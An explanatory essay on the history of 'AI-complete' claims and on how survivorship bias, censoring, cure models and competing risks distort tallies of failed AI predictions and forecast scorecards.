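# Survivorship and selection effects in the track record of AI-completeness claims

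## What is an AI-completeness claim, and what is inferred from the ones that failed?

A task is AI-complete if no machine can do it without general intelligence, meaning the ability to handle most cognitive tasks, including new ones, at roughly human level. Researchers have applied the label, or the idea behind it, to tasks such as chess, translation and interpreting photographs. Machines have since done several of these tasks, and some of those machines were narrow systems, built for one task or a small family of tasks. Some writers conclude from this history that the next AI-completeness claim is probably wrong too. Whether the history supports that conclusion depends a good deal on how the failed claims were selected.

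### Where the term came from

The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined "AI-complete" in the 1980s. In *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, a paper on the use of AI by diplomats and defence officials, Mallery (1988) credits her in a footnote and explains that an AI-complete problem is as difficult as "making computers as intelligent as people". Erik Mueller had already used the term in his 1987 dissertation, where he called daydreaming another AI-complete problem.

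Montalvo modeled AI-completeness on NP-completeness, a concept from the theory of computation. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Every problem in NP can be converted quickly into any NP-complete problem, so a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all of NP. The analogous idea in AI is that certain tasks draw on so much of the mind that solving one would in effect solve the rest.

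The term soon reached the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang. Its *AI-complete* entry gives two examples: "The Vision Problem", building a system that sees as well as a human, and "The Natural Language Problem", building one that understands and speaks a language as well as a human. An encyclopedia of AI edited by Stuart Shapiro in 1992 listed four problems under the heading: natural language understanding, problem solving, knowledge representation and reasoning, and vision. In *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, Yampolskiy gathered more from the literature, including machine translation, common-sense planning, working out which sense of a word a writer intends, and change management for biomedical ontologies. He also lists foreign policy, citing Mallery, although Mallery's footnote is attached to a sentence about computers understanding text.

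Yampolskiy tried to make the analogy with NP-completeness exact. He imagines a function that takes any question as text and returns the answer that the person best able to answer it would give. An AI problem is one this function can solve. An AI problem is AI-complete if every other AI problem can be converted into it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, is easily shown to qualify, because an examiner can put any problem to the machine as a question. Most people use the term less precisely.

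### Three claims under one name

In the strict sense, an AI-completeness claim is the claim that a machine must have general intelligence to do the named task. Two other claims often accompany it.

One form of AI-completeness claim is that any system that does the task has general intelligence. This is logically equivalent to the claim that the task requires general intelligence, so a person who is certain of either must accept both. The difference appears in how people respond when a machine does the task. Someone who treats the requirement as open to test will look at how the machine works and what else it can do, and will drop the claim if the machine turns out to be narrow, whereas someone who treats success as proof will credit the machine with general intelligence and stop looking. Under the second policy no claim could ever fail, so a count of failures makes sense only if there is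 evidence about a machine's generality apart from its success at the task.

The other claim that accompanies an AI-completeness claim is a forecast that the task will remain unsolved for a long time. Mallery wrote that because understanding text is AI-complete, "its full solution may be quite distant", and the Jargon File entry describes an AI-complete problem as one that is "just too hard". The forecast follows only if general intelligence is far off. Someone who expects general intelligence in five years can consistently believe that a task requires it and will be solved in five years. A problem can also count as hard whether or not it requires general intelligence. Yampolskiy cites a 2003 definition from computer security, by Luis von Ahn and colleagues, under which an AI problem is hard if no current program solves it and the AI community agrees that a solution is hard to find.

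The standard definitions mix these claims. In Shapiro's encyclopedia, as Yampolskiy quotes it, general intelligence "may be needed" to interpret images, and interpreting them correctly "implies" general intelligence. LessWrong's *AI-complete* page defines a problem as AI-complete if solving it is "equivalent to" creating artificial general intelligence (AGI).

### Hofstadter's chess player

The best-known example, though it does not use the term "AI-complete", is in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), where the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter answered questions about the future of AI with what he labelled speculations. One question was whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone. Hofstadter answered no. Programs might come that could beat anyone, "but they will not be exclusively chess players". They would be generally intelligent and as temperamental as people, and one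 might turn down a game because chess bored it and it would rather talk about poetry.

Retellings have altered the wording, mostly in small ways. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* has "chess programs" where the book has "chess players". A passage from the blog Astral Codex Ten, reproduced on the Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Douglas Hofstadter* page, makes a larger change by requiring the machine only to beat a grandmaster. Computers did that in tournament play in 1988, nine years before one beat the world champion in a match. Both the blog and later writers also state the speculation more firmly, as a prediction or an argument.

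IBM's chess computer Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote his review between the two matches and already considered the speculation "thoroughly disproved", although the machine could then beat almost everyone, but not Kasparov. He reasoned from how Deep Blue worked. It could only produce excellent moves. It had no capacity for learning or abstraction, and it could not have answered a beginner's question such as whether a bishop now on a black square will ever stand on a white one. Chess is such a clean case because the evidence that Deep Blue was narrow came from its design and from everything it could not do, and did not depend on anyone's opinion of its chess.

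Davis also thought Hofstadter was "profoundly right" in a deeper sense. Kasparov had won in 1996 by stepping outside the game, working out where the machine was weak and steering play there. Davis took that power of abstraction to be the book's real subject, and added that the point would stand even if a later machine won. Perhaps so, but a point that doesn't depend on who wins is different from the claim about programs that can beat anyone, and the rematch was evidence against that claim.

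### From failed claims to the next claim

The inference that people draw from cases like this one has seven steps when written out.

1. At various times, informed people said of particular tasks that no machine without general intelligence could do them.
2. Machines later did a good many of those tasks.
3. The machines were narrow systems.
4. So those claims were false.
5. The claims that failed are typical of AI-completeness claims in general.
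6. The next such claim resembles the earlier ones, and nothing known about its task sets it apart.
7. So the next such claim is probably false.

Anyone can check steps 1 through 4 against the record, case by case, and one narrow system is enough to refute one claim. The remaining steps are inductive. They rely on a tally, meaning a count of the tasks that narrow systems have solved, as evidence about AI-completeness claims in general. A tally is persuasive only to the extent that the claims about those tasks are typical.

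*A very short history of some times we solved AI* (Togelius, 2020) comes close to making the full argument and then goes further. Togelius, who works on AI in games, wrote a series of mock announcements, each declaring that a machine had just done the thing that takes real intelligence. They cover the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 of the first 52 theorems of *Principia Mathematica* in 1956, then Deep Blue, then AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, and then the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose entries are identical. He concludes that there is probably no such thing as general intelligence, only a collection of strategies for particular problems. A machine with the human range of abilities seems possible to him but perhaps not worth building, and he ends by recommending narrow AI, meaning work on the many specific problems still to solve.

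Togelius calls his list "very selective" and says it holds the first examples he thought of. It is also limited as evidence for step 1, because the mock announcements parody people who saw a success and declared the machine intelligent, and do not name anyone who had said beforehand that the task needed general intelligence. The list works well as a warning against treating success as proof, but it would need claimants and dates to support the seven-step inference. Hofstadter's sentence has both, which may be why writers keep going back to it.

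The same history supports a more worrying conclusion, according to a passage on the Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki. People have been surprised "again and again" by how much AI systems can do without being generally intelligent, as with chess, so very capable and unpredictable systems may arrive while observers still deny that they are truly intelligent.

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, accepts the verdict on chess but rejects step 6. Chess programs won, he writes, because people had reduced the game to searching a tree of moves and countermoves. That was possible because chess is a well-structured problem, with a definite test for success and fixed sets of possible states and moves. Deciding how to respond to climate change has none of these, and people do not agree on how to state the problem. If the tasks that narrow systems solved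 were all well-structured, those successes are weak evidence about tasks that are not.

He makes another point that bears on step 3: an examiner who sees only a machine's answer cannot tell whether a special or a general method produced it. In one of his examples, two opposite corners, both red, are cut from a chequered board of 64 squares, and the task is to decide whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62. A program could try every arrangement and report that none works, which settles the question only for that board. Or it could use the fact that each domino covers one red and one black square, while the board now has 30 red squares and 32 black, which settles the question for larger boards as well. Both programs give the same correct answer, so a machine's success does not show whether it is general or narrow.

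Yampolskiy gives a different reason to set chess apart. A starting position on a standard board can encode very little information, so nobody can convert an arbitrary question into a chess problem, and chess therefore fails his definition of AI-complete. The distinction may be sound, but he drew it about fifteen years after Deep Blue's victory. It would be stronger evidence against the inference if someone had used it before 1997 to identify chess as the task that a narrow system would master.

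### Four states of a claim

At any date, an AI-completeness claim is in one of four states.

- It is refuted if its task has fallen to a narrow system, at the level the claim named. Hofstadter's speculation about chess is in this state.
- Its task may have fallen only to a general model. Such an event is what the claim would lead one to expect, though it does not prove the claim, since a narrow system might still do the same task later.
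- It is unresolved, or in statisticians' language censored, if its task has not fallen by the date of the count. In the 1991 edition of the Jargon File, as Yampolskiy quotes it, all attempts "so far (1991)" at human-level vision and language had foundered. The copy at Cool Jargon of the Day has the same sentence with the year 1996, and a later edition has 2003.
- It is unscorable if it is too vague for judges to agree on what would settle it. Yampolskiy counts question answering as AI-complete only when a question may refer back to earlier ones; stand-alone questions he thought within reach of Watson, the IBM system that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Someone who wrote only that "question answering needs general intelligence" left it open whether Watson had refuted the claim.

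People disagree about where the border between the first two states lies because they disagree about which of today's models are general. Togelius holds that GPT-3 showed a machine can produce superficially coherent text without general intelligence, which would refute a claim that such text requires it. Roitblat also denies that current language models are general, arguing that people choose the problems, the training data and the network design, while the machine only adjusts numerical parameters. Someone who considers the breadth of a single language model's abilities to be general intelligence will count the same event as a task solved by a general model, even if they agree with Togelius and Roitblat on the facts about the task.

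### Base rates and missing aircraft

Step 5 of the inference is about a base rate, the share of cases in a group that turned out a given way. A forecaster uses this share as a starting estimate for the next case. The group is called the reference class, and choosing it requires judgement. Hofstadter's speculation, for example, belongs among claims about board games, claims from the 1970s and claims by students of the mind, and the share of failures may differ between these groups.

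Suppose, with invented figures, that people made a hundred AI-completeness claims and narrow systems refuted thirty of them. A forecaster who knew nothing else would start with a 30 percent chance that the next claim will be refuted. Now suppose someone compiles a list of claims by recalling tasks that narrow systems solved. The list would contain the same thirty false claims whether people had made forty claims in total or four thousand.

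That distortion is a selection effect, which arises when the way cases enter a sample is related to how they turned out. Survivorship bias is a selection effect in which only the cases that passed some filter are left to count. The standard example comes from the Second World War, when the statistician Abraham Wald studied the damage enemy fire had done to aircraft but could inspect only those that came back. Wald saw that if returning aircraft had few hits to the engine, the likely reason was that aircraft hit there had not returned. Extra armour therefore probably belonged where the returning aircraft had the fewest holes, not where they had the most.

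In a tally of tasks that AI has since solved, the listed claims correspond to the aircraft that returned. "Survivorship" is a slightly awkward word for claims that failed, but here it means that they were counted. Claims about tasks that remain unsolved correspond to the aircraft that never came back. Wald could correct for the missing aircraft because his method started from the number that had taken off, but neither Togelius's list nor the Astral Codex Ten passage gives the total number of claims made.

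## What happens to the count when unresolved claims are left out?

Knowing the total number of AI-completeness claims would help, but it would not be enough, because claims can be refuted before they can be confirmed. An engineer can refute a claim at any time by building a narrow system that does the task. IBM refuted Hofstadter's speculation about chess eighteen years after he published it. Confirming it would have required general systems that beat everyone at chess while narrow programs still could not. Until general systems exist, no AI-completeness claim can be confirmed, so every settled claim is a refuted one. From the first refutation onwards, the refuted share of settled claims is therefore 100 percent, whether nearly all AI-completeness claims are false or nearly all are true.

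The asymmetry is partly logical, because one success by a narrow system refutes an AI-completeness claim, while any number of failures leaves it open. We would expect failures whether the task requires general intelligence or is merely hard.

Some people think today's language models are general, which would mean that the period when claims could resolve only one way has recently ended. But hardly anyone thinks general machines existed before about 2020, and most of the well-known claims that fell did so before then.

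### A hundred invented claims

An example with invented figures shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that in a single year a hundred people each name a different task and claim that it requires general intelligence. Forty of them are right and sixty are wrong, and no general system appears during the period in question. Each task in the sixty false claims has a 3 percent chance per year (the hazard rate) of being solved by a narrow system, if none has solved it already. After t years, 60 × 0.97^t of these tasks are still unsolved. After 30 years, about 24 are unsolved and narrow systems have solved about 36.

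Of all the claims, 60 percent are actually false, and a forecaster would want that number as the base rate for the next claim of the same kind. In year 30, counting only the settled claims gives a false rate of 100 percent (36 out of 36), which is 40 points too high. Counting the share of all claims that narrow systems have refuted gives 36 percent, which is 24 points too low.

The full count at least becomes more accurate with time. It rises from 16 percent after ten years to 27 percent after twenty and 50 percent after sixty, and it would eventually get close to 60 percent. The tally that leaves out unresolved claims reaches 100 percent when the first task is solved and stays there, and it would do the same if only five of the hundred claims were false.

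Meanwhile, the share of standing claims that are true rises as false ones drop out. It is 40 percent at the start, about 62 percent by year 30 (40 of 64), and about 80 percent by year 60. In this invented world, "AI-completeness claims usually fail" is a fair description of new claims but not of those that have stood for sixty years, and the tally doesn't show this difference.

### Censoring and the Kaplan–Meier estimator

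Medical statisticians meet the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They know only that those patients survived longer than the time observed, a situation called right-censoring. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) lists three ways it arises: the study closes before the event, the researchers lose track of the patient, or something else happens to the patient that prevents further follow-up. Similarly, a task may still be unsolved on the date of the count, people may have stopped checking whether anyone has solved it, or a general system may solve it first.

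Lists such as Togelius's leave out unresolved claims altogether, which statisticians call truncation. This is worse than censoring, where an unresolved claim still appears in the data with a date up to which its task remained unsolved. Somebody has to add the missing claims before methods for censored data can help.

Leaving them out distorts how quickly claims appear to fail, as well as how often. Calling Bullshit, a website about misleading uses of data, discusses a 2015 graph of musicians' ages at death that appeared to show that blues, jazz and gospel were fairly safe occupations and that punk, metal and especially rap were extremely dangerous. But the newer genres had not existed long enough for many of their performers to die old. Rappers who will die at eighty were still alive, so they were not on the graph. In the same way, any AI-completeness claim from 2020 that is already on a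 list of refuted claims must have failed within a few years. A reader of the list could easily conclude that claims now fail faster than they used to, even if the hazard rate had never changed.

The standard way to use censored cases without guessing how each one ends comes from Kaplan and Meier (1958), in *Nonparametric estimation from incomplete observations*. Their estimator is

S(t) = ∏ (1 − d/n)

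where S(t) is the estimated share of tasks still standing t years after the claim. The product has one factor for each time, up to t, at which a task falls. In each factor, n is the number of tasks under observation just before that time and d is the number that fall at it.

In an example with five claims, three of the tasks were solved, 10, 20 and 40 years after the claims about them were made. The other two tasks are still unsolved today, 30 and 50 years after their claims.

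| Years since the claim | Tasks under observation | Event | Factor | Estimated share standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | one falls | 4/5 | 80% |
| 20 | 4 | one falls | 3/4 | 60% |
| 30 | 3 | one last seen standing | none | 60% |
| 40 | 2 | one falls | 1/2 | 30% |
| 50 | 1 | one last seen standing | none | 30% |

By a simple count, three of the five tasks, or 60 percent, have fallen. The estimator gives a share of 70 percent by year 40. The simple count treats the 30-year-old claim as if it had been observed standing for 40 years. The estimator assumes that after year 30 this claim is as likely to fall as the two older claims that were still under observation then. One of those two fell at year 40, so the estimator counts half of the younger claim's one-fifth share as fallen, which adds ten percentage points.

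Clark and colleagues point out that when no case drops out early, the estimate equals the ordinary proportion. For the hundred claims in the example, all made in the same year, the estimator would therefore give 36 percent fallen at year 30, the same as the full count. It corrects for claims of different ages, but it cannot supply information about years that nobody has yet observed. Its last steps can also be unreliable, since few cases remain by then. In the table, the drop from 60 percent to 30 depends on a single task.

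The estimator also assumes that the time at which a case drops out of view is unrelated to when its event would have come, an assumption that Kaplan and Meier said "deserves careful scrutiny". *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* (Barenbrug, Godding and colleagues, 2026) describes how it can fail. Patients who respond badly to a drug may move to another hospital, so they leave the data just when they are most likely to stop taking it, and the drug looks better than it is. People may likewise stop following an AI task because it looks hopeless, leaving easier-than-average tasks under observation. Statisticians can give extra weight to the remaining cases that resemble the lost ones, but this corrects only for measured differences.

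### Tasks that may never fall

Ordinary survival analysis has another feature that suits patients better than tasks. Everyone dies eventually, whereas a true AI-completeness claim is about a task that will never fall to a narrow system. Cancer researchers faced a similar difficulty with relapse, because some treated patients never have one. From about 1950 they developed cure models, which Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, explain and then criticise. The basic form is

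S(t) = p + (1 − p)S₀(t)

Here p is the share of tasks that never fall, and S₀(t) is the share of the other tasks that have not fallen after t years. In the example of the hundred claims, p is 0.4 and S₀(t) is 0.97^t, so S(30) is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.40, or 0.64. As t grows, S₀(t) shrinks toward zero and S(t) flattens out at p. Someone who could watch for long enough would be able to read p off the plateau. Even then, p would be an upper limit on the share of true claims, because a task also never falls if a narrow system could do it but nobody ever tries to automate it.

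Nobody can observe the tasks for long enough to tell how many of the claims are true. In a second hypothetical world, none of the hundred claims is true, and each unsolved task has about a 1.5 percent chance of being solved each year. After 30 years, about 36 tasks would have been solved there, the same as in the first world.

| Years since the claims | Falls if 40 claims are true (hazard rate 3%) | Falls if no claim is true (hazard rate about 1.5%) |
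|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 14 |
| 20 | 27 | 26 |
| 30 | 36 | 36 |
| 60 | 50 | 59 |
| 100 | 57 | 77 |

During the first 30 years, the two worlds' counts never differ by more than about two falls. Chance alone would commonly move a count of this size by about four, even if each task fell independently of the others. An observer in year 30 who knew every claim and every date would still have no good way to tell whether 40 percent of the claims were true or none were. A third world, with sixty true claims and a hazard rate of 7.4 percent, would also have 36 falls by year 30, although it would have had noticeably more falls in its first decade than the other two.

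*Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction* (Yuen and Musta, 2026) describes the general problem using patients: while some cases are censored, nobody can distinguish those who are cured from those who have yet to relapse. If a study is too short, the apparent plateau is too high and the estimated share of cures is too large. A sceptic about narrow AI who called all 64 tasks still standing in year 30 AI-complete would make the same mistake, with an overestimate of 24 points in the first world and 64 in the second.

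Yuen and Musta propose treating follow-up as sufficient when an uncured patient has less than a small chance, say 1 percent, of relapsing after the study ends. At a hazard rate of 3 percent a year, a task that will eventually be solved has a 1 percent chance of remaining unsolved after about 150 years. At 1.5 percent, it takes about 300 years. The term "AI-complete" is only about forty years old. Yuen and Musta also recommend that researchers who are unsure assume follow-up has been too short, because wrongly assuming it is sufficient does more damage. By that standard, no one can yet infer the share of AI-completeness claims that are true from the tasks that remain unsolved.

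### When a general system gets there first

Once general systems exist, a task can leave the pool of unsolved tasks when either a narrow system or a general one solves it first. Statisticians call events competing risks when one prevents another, as when a patient dies before a cancer can return.

Treating a first success by a general system as another case of censoring would assume an answer to the question in dispute. The task would be recorded as unsolved by any narrow system up to that date, and the Kaplan–Meier calculation would then give it the same chance of later being solved by a narrow system as the tasks still in the pool. According to the AI-completeness claim, it has no such chance.

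It also gives impossible totals. In the example of the five claims, a general system might have done the task of the 30-year-old claim in that claim's thirtieth year. If that event counts as censoring, the estimated share of tasks done by narrow systems by year 40 is still 70 percent. Applying the same method to general systems, with the narrow systems' successes now counted as censoring, gives one success among the three tasks left at year 30, or 33 percent. The two shares add up to 103 percent, although no system has done one of the five tasks.

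Cumulative incidence avoids this. At each date, one multiplies the share of all tasks that have not yet fallen to a narrow or general system by the fraction of those tasks that fall to a narrow system at that date, then adds the result to a running total. A second running total covers falls to general systems. In the example, each fall removes one-fifth of the original tasks, so by year 40, 60 percent have fallen to narrow systems, 20 percent have fallen to general systems, and 20 percent have not fallen.

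Ranstam, Kärrholm and colleagues (2011), in *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data*, work through a similar case with five hip-replacement patients, some of whom die before their implant can fail. Kaplan–Meier gives a 25 percent risk of failure over ten years, and cumulative incidence gives 20 percent. With real data the gap can be small. Among 84,843 operations in the Danish hip register, the two methods gave 4.3 and 4.1 percent after five years. The gap grew as more patients died, and after ten years the figures were 8.5 and 7.2 percent. For AI tasks, the gap could quickly become much larger if a general model took over many tasks within a few years.

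Ignoring the competing event can also make the wrong cases look immune. Putter and Andersen reanalysed 1,406 leukaemia patients who had received bone marrow transplants, of whom 154 relapsed and 343 died without relapsing. A cure model put the chance of never relapsing at 87 percent for patients over 30 and 84 percent for younger ones. The difference could have been due to chance, but it suggested that older patients were cured more often. The fuller analysis showed that older patients died without relapsing at about twice the rate of younger ones, and many of them had not lived long enough to relapse. Similarly, a kind of task could look resistant to narrow systems because general models took it up early.

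The appropriate figure depends on the question. Ranstam and colleagues suggest that a patient considering surgery wants to know how the implant will do while the patient is alive, which is closer to the Kaplan–Meier figure, while a health service planning future operations needs the cumulative incidence. An AI-completeness claim is about what narrow systems could do at all, so it resembles the patient's question, which is harder to answer. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology*, a guide for cancer researchers, explains that the Kaplan–Meier estimate requires the competing events to be independent, which the data cannot test. Cumulative incidence doesn't require this assumption, but it describes only what happened first, which depends on how soon general systems arrived.

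In the example of the hundred claims, the tally depends heavily on when general systems arrive. Suppose they appear in year 30 and promptly do all 64 tasks still standing. The share of settled claims that are refuted drops from 100 percent to 36 percent, though the same claims are true as before. The tally had understated the share of true claims and now overstates it, since 24 of the 64 claims that seem borne out are false. In the world with no true claims, the tally would also show 36 claims refuted and 64 seemingly borne out. The records of the two worlds would have differed by year 60, but general systems do the standing tasks before then. Anyone keeping count should keep watching these tasks in case a narrow system does one later, although fewer people may bother to build one when a general system already works.

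### Why the hazard rate is unlikely to be steady

All these figures depend on a hazard rate that stays the same from year to year and from task to task, and neither assumption is plausible for AI.

A task's chance of being solved in a given year depends on the computing power, money and methods available that year. Large neural networks arrived decades after a claim made in 1979 but were already available when a claim was made in 2020. Kaplan–Meier curves measured in years since the claim group such claims together, and Clark and colleagues warn that the method requires early and late entrants to have the same prospects. Using calendar years or a measure of research effort as the time scale would be an improvement, but either requires somebody to decide how progress in the field relates to progress on a particular task.

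Estimates made during a lull are especially misleading. Putter and Andersen simulated 5,000 patients whose hazard rate rose and fell in waves, coming close to zero at regular intervals. All of them would eventually have had the event, so the true cured fraction was zero. When observation ended during the first lull, the survival curve flattened, the data passed formal tests for a plateau and for sufficient follow-up, and a cure model estimated that about 55 percent of patients were cured. When observation ended during the next lull, the estimate was 25 percent. AI research has also had lulls, the funding slumps of the 1970s and late 1980s known as AI winters, and a count made during one of them could have made many tasks look permanently out of reach.

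The test that Yuen and Musta propose can also be unreliable when progress comes in bursts. It relies mainly on events becoming no more frequent toward the end of the period, and a late surge would violate that condition. One advance may also solve several tasks at once, in which case the count contains less independent evidence than its size suggests.

Differences between tasks are even harder to deal with. Suppose once more that none of the hundred claims is true, but that sixty tasks have a hazard rate of 3 percent and forty very hard ones have a rate of 0.1 percent. About 37 claims would then fall by year 30 and 53 by year 60, compared with 36 and 50 in the world with forty true claims. Even sixty years of observation would hardly distinguish tasks that are impossible for a narrow system from tasks that are very hard for one. That distinction may not matter to a forecaster interested only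 in the next few decades, but it does matter to someone who wants to know whether the claims are true.

### Questions that can resolve early only as yes

Researchers have measured a milder version of one-sided resolution on forecasting platforms. Many questions there ask whether something will happen by a given date. Such a question can resolve yes on any day before the deadline, but it can resolve no only once the deadline arrives. On Metaculus, a website that collects probability forecasts from the public, one question asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. They did so in August 2021, five years before the question could have resolved no.

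Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, examined how leaving out unresolved forecasts affects forecasters' apparent accuracy. He first simulated 100,000 events and an ideal forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. Whenever he checked the results before all the deadlines had passed, events seemed to happen more often than forecast. This was because the sample included events that had happened early but left out those that could still happen before their deadlines, many of which would not. Forecasts and outcomes matched only at the final date.

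He then took 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions. Of the questions, 35 had deadlines later than August 2024, when he collected the data. Including those 35 raised the frequency of yes outcomes for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points. That distortion is modest, but it came from fewer than 2 percent of the questions, whereas every entry in a tally of AI-completeness claims is an early yes.

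Lehmann proposes keeping only the questions whose deadlines have passed, even if this means discarding known outcomes, and Metaculus makes such an adjustment in its public track record. AI-completeness claims have no deadlines, so applying the rule strictly would leave nothing to count. One could instead set a fixed period, taking every recorded claim that is at least thirty years old and calculating the share of tasks that narrow systems solved within thirty years of the claim. For the hundred invented claims, that share is 36 percent. It would be a sound base rate for thirty-year forecasts if conditions stayed similar, but it would still not give the share of claims that are false.

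Including unresolved questions can change the conclusion drawn from a forecasting record. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, written by Charles Dillon for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, looked at 41 questions that asked when some AI development would occur. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than forecasters expected. Taken alone, those seven suggest that AI was moving faster than the forecasters had thought. Dillon then considered the unresolved questions as well. Forecasters had given eleven of the 41 at least a 25 percent chance of resolving by the time of the analysis, and their probabilities implied at least about six resolutions among the eleven, but only four had resolved. This suggests that, if anything, the forecasters had expected too much progress.

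The sample is small, and Dillon thought one of the overdue questions should perhaps have resolved as a yes. Someone who had written many of the unresolved questions told him that up to 40 overdue ones would be resolved within weeks, but eighteen months later this had not happened. A question can therefore stay open because nobody has recorded the outcome, which is a reason to check supposedly unresolved AI-completeness claims before counting them as standing.

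*Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* reports that users of Metaculus and a similar site, PredictionBook, tended to overestimate the chance of a yes. Early resolution makes yeses look too common, so it can make forecasters with this bias look better calibrated than they are.

### The AI Forecast Ledger

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a public scorecard that lists open forecasts but leaves them out of its score until they are settled. Its issue of 4 September 2026 listed eleven prominent predictions about AI, five of them settled. The prediction that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The other four had missed, among them the prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years of 2016 and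 that hospitals should stop training them. The headline score was 1 of 5, or 20 percent. It excluded the six open forecasts, three of which were listed as "on track".

The final score could range from 1 of 11 (9 percent), if none of the six open forecasts comes true, to 7 of 11 (64 percent), if all of them do. The five settled forecasts had target dates of 2021 or 2025, while the open ones run from 2027 into the 2030s. Since all five deadlines have passed, 20 percent is a fair score for forecasts with short deadlines, though it comes from a very small sample and is a weak guide to the longer ones. If one of the open forecasts comes true before its deadline, counting it as a hit while the others are still open will introduce early-resolution bias.

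Leaving out the Ledger's open entries makes optimists about AI look bad, because most of its settled entries are bold promises that expired. A tally of AI-completeness claims that counts only the tasks AI has since solved makes sceptics look bad instead. One open entry in the Ledger, the AI researcher Yann LeCun's forecast that human-level AI is about a decade away, resembles a sceptic's claim. The arrival of such a system could refute it any day, but it can't be confirmed until most of the decade has passed, so until then it can enter the score only as a miss.

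Pending forecasts can also disappear from a list without changing its headline score. In mid-August the AI Forecast Ledger listed twelve forecasts, including a pending one about AI agents earning revenue. The September list had eleven, without that one. The score was 1 of 5 both times. If the score had counted every listed forecast in the denominator, it would have changed from 1 in 12 to 1 in 11, and readers would have had a reason to ask what happened to the missing forecast.

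Short, uniform deadlines avoid most of these problems. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes roughly ten predictions for the following twelve months and grades them in the next edition. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. The score is 48 percent if partial hits count for nothing and 57 percent if they count for half, and waiting longer would not remove that difference. Because each edition's predictions come due together, neither hits nor misses enter the count earlier. But the record covers only what people expect within a year, and few AI-completeness claims are about anything that soon.

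## What can be done with claims too vague to score?

A deadline helps only if judges can agree on whether the event has happened, and for many claims about machines they could not. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) lists sixteen early examples of the form "no machine will ever do X", which it attributes to critics who would grant that machines could do many other things. These claims go further than AI-completeness claims, since they rule out every machine, including a generally intelligent one, but they are hard to score for the same reason.

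A judge could score three of the sixteen more or less as they stand: making mistakes, learning from experience, and making someone fall in love with the machine. Eight others need a standard first: being resourceful, being beautiful, having initiative, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, using words properly, behaving in as many different ways as a person, and doing something really new. For example, a program that prints a random fifty-digit number almost certainly prints one that nobody has written down before, but a critic who said that machines could do nothing "really new" did not mean that kind of novelty. The remaining five are being kind, being friendly, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, and being the subject of one's own thought. On the usual reading, these concern what goes on inside the machine, so a critic who believes that something can act kindly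 without being kind would not accept any test of behaviour.

Turing would have sorted the list differently. He took the complaint about diversity of behaviour to mean only that machines had little storage capacity, which an engineer can measure. For the complaint that a machine can't do anything "really new", he considered the version that a machine can never surprise us, and answered that machines often surprised him. In both cases he replaced a vague claim with a precise one and refuted the precise one. A critic can always reply that they meant something else, and Turing did not expect his answer about surprise to silence anyone.

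Turing also noted that people seldom gave any support for such claims, and he thought most rested on induction. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, all of them ugly, built for one narrow purpose and limited in what they do, and concludes that machines must be like that. Turing compared this to English children deciding that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He objected that the machines of 1950 were a poor sample of possible machines. People who generalise from failed claims to all claims also rely on a poor sample, and vagueness makes it worse, because claims too vague to fail cannot appear among the failures.

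### How often predictions are too vague to grade

Dan Luu's 2022 audit of technology predictions gives some idea of how common the problem is. Luu, a software engineer, tried to grade eight well-known futurists but could give only three an accuracy rate: 10% for Patrick Dixon, 7% for Ray Kurzweil and 3% for Michio Kaku. John Naisbitt's predictions were too vague, as were most of Alvin Toffler's. Jacque Fresco and Gerard O'Neill had written mostly about dates that are still far off, and Luu found too few predictions by Buckminster Fuller to rate him. The percentages also leave out some vague statements, such as Kaku's sentences saying that something "may" happen, which are true whether it happens or not. Naisbitt's predictions seemed more accurate than most of the others' when read for general direction, but the one concrete prediction Luu found in his book was wrong.

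For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky asked the consultancy Arb Research to collect predictions from the non-fiction of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb marked each prediction as correct, incorrect, or "ambiguous/near-miss". Of the 458 predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead, 69, or 15 percent, went into the last group. The rate was 10 percent for Heinlein, 15 for Clarke and 21 for Asimov. Some of these were near misses and not vague. But most of the predictions had no clear date, and Arb generally gave them the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. Without that assumption, many more would have been impossible to grade.

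In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong (2013) split Kurzweil's 1999 forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and had nine volunteers rate them on a five-point scale, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Of their assessments, 42 percent were true or weakly true and 46 percent were false or weakly false, leaving about 12 percent undecided. A second group of volunteers, from the website Youtopia, was harsher, with 30 percent true, 57 percent false and about 13 percent undecided. Other volunteers later graded Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019, with 10 percent undecided, according to Slashdot.

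These shares are low partly because of the instructions. Armstrong told the volunteers to decide for themselves what words such as "routinely" and "most" meant, and to give an ambiguous prediction no benefit of the doubt. His example was "Two mighty towers will fall", which seems to fit the attacks of September 11, 2001 but would have fitted many other events too. A volunteer who follows this rule will often mark a vague prediction false instead of undecided. Two volunteers can also read a statement differently and confidently reach different verdicts. Such a statement is effectively unscorable, even though neither volunteer ticked "cannot decide".

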